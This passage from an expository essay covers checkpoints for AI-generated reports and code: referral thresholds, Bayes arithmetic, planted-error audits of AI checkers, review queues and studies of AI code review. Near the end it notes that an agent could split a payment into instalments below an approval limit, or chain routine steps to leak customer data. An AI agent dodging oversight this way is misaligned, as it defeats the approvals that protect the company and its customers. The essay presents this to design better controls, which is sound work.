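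The institute could use this rule:

- **Pass** an item only if every required test has returned a clear pass.
- **Stop** it and return it to the author if a fixed rule finds a plain fault, such as an empty table.
- **Refer** it to a person if a test returns no verdict, if two tests disagree, or if a reference fails a lookup or does not match its record. Any conclusion that readers are likely to act on should go to an expert as well.

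Kim and colleagues suggest that the checker treat a cited paper as uncertain if it is missing from only one database. There is better reason to suspect fabrication if the paper is missing from all of them or if its details contradict the record. Even then, they recommend that a person review the flag, because it amounts to accusing a named author.

Some AI checkers also give a probability that an item is faulty. The institute then has to decide how high this must be to justify a referral. If *q* is the probability, *a* the share of faults the expert would catch and *h* the cost of the expert's time, a referral pays when

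*q* × *a* × (*L* − *R*) > *h*

where *L* is again the loss from a published error and *R* the cost of repairing it beforehand. Suppose the expert catches 90% of faults and spends 15 minutes at $120 an hour, so *h* is $30. With a repair cost of $50 and a loss of $5,000, the institute should refer any report with more than about a 0.7% chance of being faulty. If the loss were only $200, the threshold would be about 22%. A fixed cut-off such as "refer anything below 90% confidence" would let through far too many reports in the first case and refer too many in the second.

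The probability must come from past results, because a model's stated confidence can be badly wrong. In Kim and colleagues' main comparison, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of about 5 percentage points for Opus 4.7 and 30 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To estimate the probability, the institute can record how often past reports with a similar score turned out to be faulty.

The person who receives a referral needs enough evidence to judge the item without repeating the whole search. For a citation, the screen should show:

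- the sentence in the draft, with the reference as the author gave it
- the database record, with any differences marked
- the passage from the source, with enough text around it to show the context
- the test that raised the doubt, and the places it searched without success.

When ICLR's system flagged a translated title, a reviewer who saw the two titles side by side could have cleared the paper in seconds. If she had seen only a warning that the reference might be fake, she would have had to search for it herself. To check the *Perconti* citation, a reviewer would need the brief's claim next to the relevant pages of the decision, and enough legal training to see that the decision does not support the claim.

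The AI checker's verdict should probably stay hidden until the reviewer has recorded her own. A reviewer who first sees "supported, 96% confident" is exposed to automation bias. She would still see the passage that the AI model selected, so she should be able to open the full source in case the passage leaves out something important.

The record should include her decision, her name and what she read. Someone may later ask questions like those in *Leiske v. Kidd*, where Will ordered the partner to explain what instructions he gave the paralegal, which tools they used for verification, whether any lawyer had verified the cited text, and whether the paralegal's corrections reached the final brief.

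## Measuring how much a pass proves

A pass is evidence that a report is sound, but how much to trust the report also depends on how good the drafts were before the check. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, takes both into account.

### What a pass and a stop each prove

The rule is easiest to use with odds. At the imaginary institute's error rate of 2%, the odds that a report is sound are 98 to 2, or 49 to 1. A sound report passes 95% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. The new odds are about 233 to 1, so about 0.4% of the reports that pass are still faulty.

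Before the check, the odds that a report is faulty are 1 to 49. The checkpoint stops 80% of faulty reports and 5% of sound ones, so a stop multiplies those odds by 16. The odds become 16 to 49, which means only about 25% of stopped reports are faulty.

Both results change with the error rate, even if the checkpoint stays the same. If a bad model update made 10% of reports faulty, 2.3% of passed reports and 64% of stopped reports would be faulty. The editors would probably find the checkpoint more convincing because more of its stops were correct, even though its passes had become less reliable.

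Staff are tempted to ignore the check because only 25% of the reports it stops are faulty. An editor sees a stopped report about every two working days, and there is about a one in four chance that her next five will all be false alarms. If she starts releasing stopped reports unread, she saves time and usually does no harm, so the habit is easy to keep. But a stopped report is about 57 times as likely to be faulty as one that passed. If she released half of the stopped reports unread, the institute would publish 24 faulty reports a year instead of 8.

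Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *OptArgus* that a checker that invents plausible errors "quickly becomes unusable". This is more a reasonable expectation than a finding, because they did not study how staff react. They did measure how often AI checkers invent errors, using 484 correct optimisation models, which express problems such as delivery planning in equations and code. A single AI checker reported at least one fault in 52% of the models, and a group of specialised AI checkers did so in 15%.

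Halving the institute's false alarm rate would make stops more believable, since about 40% of them would be correct, but it would hardly change the share of faulty reports among the passes. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 90% would halve that share, but only 27% of stops would be correct.

### When the editor checks only some of the claims

So far the catch rate has been fixed at 80%. But if an editor has time to check only a few claims in each report, the catch rate depends on the report's length. Bańka and Chudziak study this problem in *More Claims, Less Evidence* using the Predictive Value of Pass (PVP), the probability that an item is reliable given that it passed a check.

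Suppose a report makes *n* claims, of which *f* are false (here *f* is a number of claims, not the false alarm rate). The editor picks *b* claims at random, checks them, and passes the report if they are all true. She can choose *b* claims from *n* in C(*n*, *b*) ways, and C(*n* − *f*, *b*) of those selections contain only true claims. The probability that the faulty report passes is therefore

*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

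If a report makes 40 claims, two of them false, and an editor checks five at random, the report passes when both false claims are among the 35 she leaves unchecked. The first false claim goes unchecked with probability 35/40, and the second then goes unchecked with probability 34/39, so the faulty report passes about 76% of the time.

In this model a sound report always passes. If *p* is again the error rate, Bayes' rule gives

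PVP = (1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) + *p*·*q*)

If half of all reports are faulty, the PVP in this example is 57%. At the institute's error rate of 2%, it is 98.5%, but 98% of the drafts were sound before anyone checked them. The five checks reduce the share of faulty reports only from 2% to about 1.5%. A PVP therefore means little unless it appears beside the share of unchecked items that are sound. To match the institute's 80% catch rate, the editor would have to check 22 of the 40 claims.

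Factories use the same formula when they test a few parts from a delivery. *Acceptance Sampling*, an engineering text, describes a buyer who tests 25 parts out of 100 and accepts the delivery if none is defective. If one of the 100 is defective, the buyer accepts 75% of the time. For large deliveries, the text leaves the delivery's size out of the calculation, because the buyer wants to know what share of the parts is bad, and a sample of 25 measures that share about as well for 10,000 parts as for 100,000. An editor has a harder task, because a single false claim can mislead readers and a small sample will probably miss it in a long report.

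### Longer documents and weaker passes

Bańka and Chudziak tested their formula on artificial documents built from two public collections of claims, FEVEROUS and FEVER. Each claim has a label that records whether the evidence supports it. The evidence is text and tables in FEVEROUS, and only text in FEVER. Reliable documents contained only supported claims, and unreliable ones also contained one, two or five claims that the evidence refuted or failed to support. For every combination of settings, they built 1,000 documents of each kind and ran 20 random checks on each document. They assumed that half of all documents were unreliable.

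With two bad claims and five checks, the FEVEROUS results were as follows.

| Claims in the document | Unreliable documents that passed | All documents that passed | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.0% | 61.0% | 0.820 |
| 80 | 88.0% | 94.0% | 0.532 |

A pass on an 80-claim document was hardly better than a coin toss, because the extra true claims hid the two bad ones. A manager who watched only the pass rate would think quality had improved. FEVER gave almost the same result, with the PVP falling from 0.818 to 0.533.

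More checks help, but not enough to cancel the effect of length. For 80-claim documents with five bad claims, raising the number of checks from three to ten increased the PVP from 0.550 to 0.667. The PVP declined much less with length when the number of bad claims grew in proportion, falling from 0.819 at 10 claims to 0.761 at 80 when one claim in five was bad. Random checks are therefore weakest on long documents that are almost entirely correct, which good AI models tend to produce.

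The formula can also be used to find how many checks are needed to reach a target PVP. Bańka and Chudziak suggest accepting an item after a pass only if its PVP is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*), where *V* is the value of accepting a reliable item and *L* is the loss from accepting an unreliable one. If a sound report is worth $500 and a faulty one costs $5,000, the target is about 91%. The next table again assumes two bad claims and an even chance that the document is unreliable. The 10-claim and 80-claim rows are from Bańka and Chudziak, and the other two follow from the formula.

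| Claims in the document | Checks for a PVP of 0.8 | Checks for a PVP of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 40 | 53 |

The editor has to check about half the claims for the lower target and about two thirds for the higher one, however long the document is. Bańka and Chudziak conclude that publishers should either check more claims as documents grow or limit document length.

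The experiments confirm the arithmetic but don't show how a real editor or AI checker would perform. The program chose claims at random and used the labels to identify the bad ones, so the results were almost certain to match the formula. An editor who recognised a false claim only 80% of the time would pass the 40-claim report about 81% of the time instead of 76%.

In real documents, unlike these artificial ones, a writer who misreads a table may get five related claims wrong at once, and some false claims do much more harm than others. The model also sets the share of unreliable documents at one half whatever their length, although a longer AI draft has more chances to go wrong.

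### Random claims or the most harmful ones

An editor who can check only five claims might do better to choose the ones that would do the most harm if they were false. *VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to rank them. The system splits an AI answer to a veterinary question into separate claims, and an AI model rates how much harm each would do if it were wrong, from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). A drug dose scores higher than the year of a study, whether or not either is correct.

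VetScore then checks every claim against its cited excerpts and gives more harmful unsupported claims more weight. A claim rated 5 counts about 50 times as much as one rated 1. The scores agreed well with those of veterinary experts. Kartáč and colleagues did not test whether the ratings are a good way to choose a few claims to check, but an example shows why this may be worth trying.

Suppose one claim in a 40-claim report is false, and each claim is equally likely to be the false one. Four of the claims would each cost readers $5,000 if false, and the other 36 would cost $100 each. An editor who checks any five claims has a one-in-eight chance of finding the false one. But checking five at random prevents an average loss of about $74, while checking the four costly claims and one other prevents about $503.

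If the editor checks only the high-harm claims, a pass reveals almost nothing about the others. Authors may also take special care over claims they expect the editor to check, which would make the rest of the report look better than it is. A random sample avoids both problems and lets the editor estimate how often claims are false. The editor could check every high-harm claim and then a few of the others at random, keeping the two sets of results separate.

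### Testing with planted errors

None of these calculations is any use if the institute's catch rate is a guess. The most direct way to measure it is to plant known errors and count how many the checkpoint stops. The institute could proceed like this:

1. Take drafts that an expert has examined thoroughly and make two copies of each. Plant one serious error in the first copy, record what it is, and leave the second unchanged.
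2. Send the copies through the checkpoint among the ordinary drafts, some weeks apart, so that the editors don't recognise them as tests. Some faulty copies will pass, so a separate block must keep them all off the website.
3. Count a catch only if the checkpoint stopped the report because of the planted error.
4. Record every wrong stop, both on the unchanged copies and in ordinary work, after a person has confirmed that the report was sound.
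5. Each month, pick some passed reports at random and have an expert check every claim in them.
6. Repeat the planted-error test after any change of AI model or instructions.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on 12 AI review systems. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved citations, mathematics, numbers or general consistency, and each type came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. For example, a subtle citation error slightly misquoted a value, while a blatant one reversed the cited paper's conclusion. Each faulty copy contained only a few errors so it would resemble a real paper.

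The capable systems found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, so a tester can raise a checkpoint's score by making the planted errors more blatant. The score also varied by error type. The system with the highest overall catch rate in astrophysics found 80% of the numerical errors but only 47% of the citation errors. The institute should therefore report the catch rate for each type and severity as well as the total.

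The unchanged copies may also contain genuine mistakes. That same system raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and the judges, most of them AI models, dismissed only 2.8% as clearly false. If the institute counted every stop on an unchanged copy as a false alarm, it might lower the checkpoint's score for finding a mistake the expert had missed.

A checker can pass a planted-error test by objecting to everything if the test ignores false alarms. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 of them but made 512 comments, and Litvak did not assess whether the other comments were correct. Systems that caught more errors tended to make more comments.

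*To Err Is Human* (2025) measures how often the mistakes an AI checker reports are real and how many mistakes it finds. People examined all 316 mistakes that the checker reported in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 83.2% of them. In a separate test, the checker found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes. An organisation that looked only at the first figure would not know how many mistakes the checker misses.

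The wording of the instructions affects both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. When Zubeldia and colleagues replaced a one-sentence prompt with detailed instructions, the share of errors found by the same model with the same tools rose by 32 percentage points in astrophysics and 39 points in machine learning. Litvak notes that some suppliers update a model without changing its name, so the periodic retests should continue even if the institute has changed nothing. The institute should also retest when it adopts a new drafting model, because that model may make different kinds of errors.

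### How many planted errors are enough

If the checkpoint misses a share *m* of errors like the 60 planted in a test, its chance of catching all 60 is (1 − *m*)⁶⁰. For a miss rate of 5%, that chance is about 4.6%. If the checkpoint does catch all 60, the institute can rule out miss rates above about 5% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 3% or 4%. When the checkpoint misses none, dividing three by the number of planted errors gives this upper limit approximately. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 planted errors without a miss.

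Splitting the test by error type makes each result less certain. If the 60 errors are divided equally among four types, a checkpoint that catches all 15 errors of one type could still have a true miss rate of about 18% for that type.

When a checkpoint's score is imperfect, its true catch rate could be higher or lower than the score. If the checkpoint catches 48 of the 60, the best estimate of its catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 68% to 88%. With 40 faulty drafts a year, the institute might publish between 5 and 13 of them.

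These calculations treat the errors as independent, so planting one error in each of 60 reports is better than planting 12 in each of five. If one of the five reports is on a subject the checker handles badly, the checker could miss all 12 errors in that report. Zubeldia and colleagues allow for this by calculating their margins of error from whole papers instead of single errors.

The audit of passed reports needs an even larger sample, because so few of them are faulty. If 0.43% of passed reports are faulty, an expert who examines 100 has about a 65% chance of finding none. Even if the expert finds none, the true rate could still be 3%, which is higher than the error rate of the unchecked drafts. A clean audit of 100 reports therefore can't show that the checkpoint lowers the error rate. An audit of that size can still reveal a serious breakdown, and any error it finds is one the checkpoint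 missed.

### Why planted errors may be easier to find

Someone who plants an error by changing one figure often leaves the correct figure elsewhere in the report, and a checker can notice the contradiction. An AI system that misreads a table may repeat its mistake in the text, the chart and the headline, leaving no contradiction to notice. The person planting errors is also limited to mistakes she can think of, and the checkpoint's designer may have thought of the same ones.

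Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compare how researchers test detectors of false AI statements. They argue that a score depends on both the detector and the test, so a detector that scores well on artificial errors may not do as well on natural ones.

*HalluGen* (2025) reports such a gap for a detector of false details that image-restoration software adds to pictures. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.91 on planted details that conflicted with the original measurements, 0.77 on planted details consistent with them, and 0.73 on the software's real output. Images differ greatly from reports, but the lower score for consistent errors fits the example of the misread table.

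Training on planted errors has worked better in at least one case involving text. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector of false statements in peer reviews that was trained only on artificial examples. Among 1,161 real reviews, it found all 20 that people had identified as containing false statements. With only 20 cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. The detector also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 250, so only about 7% of its flags were correct.

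Planted errors can also be too hard, or the wrong kind. AI models found Litvak's first set so easily that he made a subtler one, partly by deleting information that a careful reader would expect. Seven of the new errors were missed by every system, and all seven were deletions. One was the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Litvak doesn't know how common such omissions are in real papers, so his catch rates can't predict how many real errors a system would miss.

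The institute can narrow this gap by planting copies of its own past mistakes. The log of stopped reports has plenty of examples, but only of errors the checkpoint can already catch. Errors found through the monthly audits and readers' corrections are more useful because the checkpoint missed them.

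## Keeping the checkpoint from slowing everything down

Every item has to wait its turn at the checkpoint. If the wait is long, authors look for ways around it and managers ask the editor to read faster, and both let errors through. The wait depends mostly on how close the rate of arriving items is to the checking capacity, which is the number of items the checkpoint can process properly in a given time.

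### Why waiting rises so steeply

Suppose an editor at the imaginary institute sets aside 100 minutes a day for checks that take ten minutes on average. She can check about 10 reports a day, and 8 arrive. Some may still have to wait, because three might come in together and one of them might take half an hour. At other times she has nothing to check, and she can't save those minutes for the next busy spell.

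The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has one checker and reports that arrive at random moments. The length of a check is so unpredictable that one already under way needs, on average, as much more time as one just starting. Let *μ* be the number of reports the checker can handle per day, *λ* the number that arrive per day and *T* the average time in days from a report's arrival to its verdict.

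When a report leaves, the reports still at the checkpoint are the ones that arrived during its stay, which is *λT* on average. A new report therefore finds about *λT* others ahead of it. Each takes 1/*μ* of a day, and so does the new report itself:

*T* = (*λT* + 1) / *μ*

Solving for *T* gives

*T* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

The table applies this to a capacity of 10 reports a day.

| Arrivals per day | Share of checking time in use | Average time to a verdict | Reports at the checkpoint, on average |
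|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 days | 99 |
| More than 10 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Going from 8 reports a day to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the average wait. In this model, about one report in 20 waits more than three times the average, which is over six days at 9.5 reports a day. At 12 a day, the backlog grows by two every working day, so 500 reports would be waiting after a year.

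Stopped reports add to the load when they come back. The institute's checkpoint stops 6.5% of reports, and if each returns once for a second check, 9.5 new reports a day become about 10.1 checks. A checkpoint that can do 10 checks a day would be 95% busy with new reports alone, but would never catch up once the returns are included.

Real queues differ from the model. If every check took exactly ten minutes, the average time at 9.5 arrivals would fall from two days to about one. Deadlines that bring in many reports on the same afternoon lengthen it. In either case, the wait rises steeply near full capacity, so a checkpoint needs some spare time to work well.

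AI can quickly use up that spare time. In *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) count 230,322 papers submitted to arXiv from January to August 2026, 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025. They think AI probably caused part of the growth, though their data can't prove it. The same increase at the institute would raise the number of reports from 8 a day to slightly more than 10.

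### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a much larger increase at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

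The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then its developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests in total as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
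| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of these changes carefully and found nothing to say, but they would probably have commented more often if they had read all of them as carefully as before.

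The delays fit the queue model. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged changes took at least 66 hours from the first piece of work to the merge. This figure fell in 2026 because the company let more changes bypass its human reviewers, not because the reviewers had caught up. For changes that received a human review with comments, the figure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still about 73 in 2026.

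He and colleagues also compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge, although they needed no more rounds of revision. The study covers one unusually enthusiastic company, so others may see smaller gains in output and less strain on reviewers.

### What a flat revert rate can show

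The company's quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that these measures miss many defects.

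A team reverts a change only after someone notices a fault, and people who review less closely may notice fewer faults. In the made-up figures below, the revert rate stays constant while quality gets much worse.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Merged changes | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Faulty changes | 40 (4%) | 248 (8%) |
| Faulty changes that someone reverts | 20 (half) | 62 (a quarter) |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% |
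| Faulty changes still in use | 20 | 186 |

Developers may also repair a fault instead of reverting the change, especially when AI can write the repair in minutes. The researchers estimate that, at the usage level of April 2026, AI had multiplied bug fixes per developer by 2.6 and all pull requests by 1.8. They couldn't tell whether the additional fixes were for old faults or new ones because they didn't have the company's records of reported bugs.

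AI wrote about 90% of the changes by the end of the study, so faults had the least time to appear in code from the months when AI wrote the most. The company could learn more by having an expert re-examine a random sample of merged changes, including some that no person had reviewed.

### Whether people still review AI-written code

Studies of open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, give conflicting answers. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody else had reviewed or commented on 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with an AI agent, compared with 19.8% of those written by people without one. Newcomers who used AI got the least scrutiny, while newcomers who didn't got the most. Gao and colleagues suspect that AI users were picking easy tasks, but did not test this.

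Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked a different collection of projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged changes written by AI agents had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written changes. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

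Part of the disagreement comes from who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of the agent-written changes in the data that Agarwal and colleagues used, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. AI-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Excluding that developer makes more sense for a checkpoint, because a developer who approves what she told an AI agent to write is still doing individual review.

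*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code with fewer human review comments per line. A person could therefore look at every change in a project but read each one less thoroughly.

Reviewers describe the same pressure. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Among those who could compare, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22% found it easier. Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. One interviewee complained that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". Only 9% of invited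 developers took part, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

### Outside approval and automatic checks

Long before AI agents, software companies tried to prevent failures by having a manager or committee outside the team approve each change. DORA, a research programme now run by Google, has used surveys to study such practices since 2014. Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported in *Accelerate* (2018) that teams with outside approval released changes less often, took longer to release them and recovered more slowly from failures, but that outside approval did not correlate with how often changes failed. DORA's 2019 report likewise found no evidence that a more formal approval process was associated with fewer failures.

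These results come from online surveys in which people described their own teams. The surveys spread partly by word of mouth, so the respondents were not a random sample of the industry. A company may also have introduced an approval committee because its changes kept failing, which would hide any benefit of the committee. And the surveys predate AI agents, so they don't measure how well committee approval works when AI writes most of the code. Still, they suggest that a slow check by people who don't know the work may add delay without catching many problems.

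Supporters of checkpoints can reply that automatic checks avoid most of the delay. A program can check a report in seconds, and an organisation can run hundreds of copies of the program at once. If the institute drafted 24 reports a day and a program cleared 70% of them, about seven would go to the editor, and each would wait about a third of a day. Without the program, her backlog would grow by 14 reports a day.

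The referred reports will probably be the difficult ones, though. If they took her 15 minutes each instead of ten, she could check only 6.7 a day and the backlog would grow again. It would also grow if the program raised many false alarms. Before introducing an automatic check, the institute therefore has to measure how many reports the check refers to the editor and how long she needs for them.

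Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, found another reason the saving may be smaller than expected. They compared 689 open-source maintainers who started using GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, an AI tool that comments on pull requests, with 1,902 who didn't. After adopting it, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and wrote or received about 14% more comments on each. Faster feedback apparently encouraged more submissions.

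Human-written changes that had been reviewed by the tool merged slightly faster than unreviewed changes, but reviewed changes from automated accounts merged more slowly. The speed advantage was smaller for larger changes. Maintainers chose whether to use the tool, and busy ones may have been more eager to adopt it, so it may not have caused all of the extra work.

The survey by Newman and colleagues is consistent with this. Most respondents who used AI for review thought it had made their reviews faster and better, yet they had at least as much difficulty keeping up as other reviewers. Reviewers who were already overloaded may have been more likely to turn to AI.

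Automatic tests can become slow as a team adds more of them. Running them on several computers at once shortens the wait but costs more. Leaving out the slowest tests is cheaper, but the team should first find out which errors only those tests catch.

### Strict checks for the riskiest items

The institute can save the editor's time by sending her only the reports most likely to be wrong. Suppose its output doubles to 16 reports a day, 12 routine summaries and 4 complicated comparisons. If she checks them all, the backlog grows by 6 a day. If a program checks the summaries and she spends 20 minutes on each comparison, she can handle 5 comparisons a day, and each takes one day on average to get through the checkpoint.

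The drawback is that someone has to sort the reports correctly. At the error rates used earlier, a year's 3,000 summaries include about 6 faulty ones, and the 1,000 comparisons include 74. If authors mislabelled one comparison in ten as a summary, about 7 faulty comparisons would miss the strict check, which is more than the number of faulty summaries.

An author with a deadline has a reason to choose the wrong label, so the institute should sort summaries by features a program can recognise, such as a table that compares several sources, and give a random sample of summaries the full check. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go without human review. A company that decides under pressure may exempt whatever changes are waiting for review.

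Letting urgent reports jump the queue is a weaker remedy. If urgent and ordinary reports take equally long to check, urgent ones wait less, but ordinary ones wait longer and the average wait stays the same. This may be worthwhile for a market report that will be useless tomorrow, but only if few authors can call their report urgent.

### Smaller reports and more checkers

Large items are a common complaint. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 60% said oversized pull requests had become more frequent since AI-assisted coding began, and 13% said less frequent. Some teams block changes above a certain size. Smaller items can shorten the wait even when the total amount of work stays the same. If the institute split each of its 8 daily reports in two and each half took five minutes to check, the editor could handle 20 halves a day. With 16 arriving, the average time at the checkpoint would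 fall from half a day to a quarter of a day.

That gain disappears easily. If opening the sources and finding the right tables takes two of the ten minutes, each half takes six minutes, and the average time rises to a day and a half. Splitting can also hide errors that are noticeable only when someone reads the whole report, such as a total in one half that contradicts a figure in the other. Splitting works best for reports that already consist of separate parts.

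Adding checkers is more predictable. When 9.5 reports arrive each day, another 50 minutes of checking a day would raise capacity from 10 reports a day to 15 and cut the average time per report from two days to about 0.2. At $60 an hour, this costs $50 a day. If each day's delay costs $10 per report, the shorter delay saves about $173 a day.

The checkers would then be idle for more than a third of the time set aside, and a manager might be tempted to cut that time, which would bring back the two-day wait. New checkers also need to know the subject, or the catch rate will fall. The company that He and colleagues studied added reviewers, but far too slowly to match the rise in pull requests.

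A remedy that takes fewer resources is to have authors do more before they submit. When Newman and colleagues asked developers about changes to how their teams work, developers most often ranked expecting authors to review their own changes first among the two most helpful. It got 27% of the votes, compared with 11% for assigning more people or hours. These votes are opinions, and nobody measured whether self-review caught more errors.

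Only expecting people to run the tests themselves has the same weaknesses as individual review. One engineering manager in the study asked everyone to run his team's AI review program before submitting a change, then asked the program the same question himself to see whether they had. The institute could go further by having its publishing system run the quick tests automatically and return any draft that fails before it reaches the editor.

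### Limiting what comes in

When none of this is enough, an organisation can limit how much people submit. A limit per author is fairest when a few people account for much of the load. Nee and colleagues found that the share of mathematics authors with ten or more arXiv submissions in eight months rose from 0.21% to 0.49% between 2025 and 2026. A cap would hardly affect most authors, but it would delay good papers from productive ones, and some people might get around it through co-authors or extra accounts.

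The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Hackaday's *The CURL Project Drops Bug Bounties Due To AI Slop* (2026) reports that they suspended it from 1 February 2026 after receiving too many false reports written with AI. A chatbot could produce a convincing report in seconds, but an experienced developer needed much longer to establish that the flaw didn't exist.

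Stopping the payments removes the main reason to submit a careless report, but also a reason to spend weeks looking for a real flaw, and some of the reports had been genuine. Readers of the article suggested a refundable fee instead. Others objected that a small fee would deter nobody while the bounties were so high, and that a large one would exclude people who came across a flaw by accident.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth had a different problem, because many of the reports he received were apparently correct. For more than 50 years he had invited readers to find mistakes in his books, and the first person to report a new one could earn at least $2.56. In *Recent News*, he advised readers who wanted a reward on where to look, because he needed help with the hardest parts.

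In November 2026 he announced that AI-assisted reports had become too numerous for him to check. According to CafeF's *AI khiến huyền thoại lập trình phải kêu cứu* (2026), he won't look at reports about a book sent after 25 November until he has updated that book's list of known errors. No book had reopened when the article appeared. He found from spot checks that most of the recent reports repeated errors others had already found, but he still wanted to verify each one carefully himself.

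Knuth loses little by ignoring a duplicate, but he can't tell which reports are duplicates without checking them somehow. Updating the lists should help, because readers can then see which errors he already knows about. A program could also group reports about the same sentence, so he would have to verify each error only once. Neither would have helped curl much, because the false reports there described flaws that didn't exist.

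### Releasing first and checking afterwards

The institute could also publish each report immediately and check it later. This would remove the wait, but the check could no longer stop errors before publication. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how quickly an error would cause harm.

Suppose the wait is two days, each day of delay costs $10 per report, and a faulty report does $5,000 of harm, half of it in the first two days. Publishing first saves $20 per report. But 1.6% of reports are faulty ones the check would have stopped, and each would do $2,500 of harm before anyone withdrew it. That averages $40 per report, so the institute should check first. If only a tenth of the harm occurred in the first two days, the average would be $8, and publishing first would be cheaper.

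Checking reports after publication doesn't reduce the work. If 12 reports arrive each day and the editor can check 10, 500 will still be waiting after a year, and readers will already be using them. Managers may also find it easier to ignore a backlog when nothing is held up.

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, explain when such a backlog becomes dangerous. They define verification debt as the checking people still have to do before they can rely on a result. An unchecked idea is harmless while everyone treats it as provisional. The debt starts to build up when someone bases another claim or a decision on it, as with the unchecked summaries in a shared store.

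For example, in October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts by an AI system. The manuscripts were at different stages of verification, and OpenAI later revised or withdrew some of them. The advantage of early release was that other mathematicians could start examining the manuscripts straight away. But anyone who built on a result that was later withdrawn would have had to correct their own work.

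Celik and Al-Hashimi propose "decision gates", points where work stops until someone has checked the claims it depends on or an accountable person has accepted the remaining risk. The institute could label new reports as unchecked and forbid its staff to use them in other reports until the editor has finished. The institute can't stop outside readers from quoting unchecked reports, so the approach works better for drafts shared inside an organisation than for a public website.

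Bodkin and colleagues propose a checkpoint for AI research that doesn't require checking everything. Independent auditors would pick important pieces of work and question the people responsible, who would have to explain them without help from AI. If they couldn't, development of that work and any release that depended on it would stop until they could. The number of audits need not grow as fast as the amount of code, so the auditors could keep up. Work they don't pick would go ahead without this check, and Bodkin and colleagues are relying on the prospect of an audit to make people understand that work anyway.

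## Checking an AI agent's actions before they take effect

When an AI agent pays an invoice or deletes a file, the check has to come before the action, because the harm may be complete within a second and impossible to reverse. Checking a report after publication can make sense, because readers take time to act on it.

An agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so a checker sees only one step at a time, whereas an editor can read a whole report before approving it. Copying a customer list into a spreadsheet is routine, and so is emailing a spreadsheet to a supplier, but together they can leak every customer's details. If a company requires approval for payments above $2,000, an agent can avoid it by paying a $4,200 bill in three instalments of $1,400. A checkpoint for actions therefore has to record what the agent has already done and check the combined effect of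 its actions as well as the latest step.

### One payment from proposal to record

Suppose a company's agent pays suppliers, and an invoice for $4,200 arrives. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. **Propose.** The agent fills in a payment order with the supplier's name, account number, amount and invoice number. It has no banking password, so it can't pay anyone except by submitting an order.
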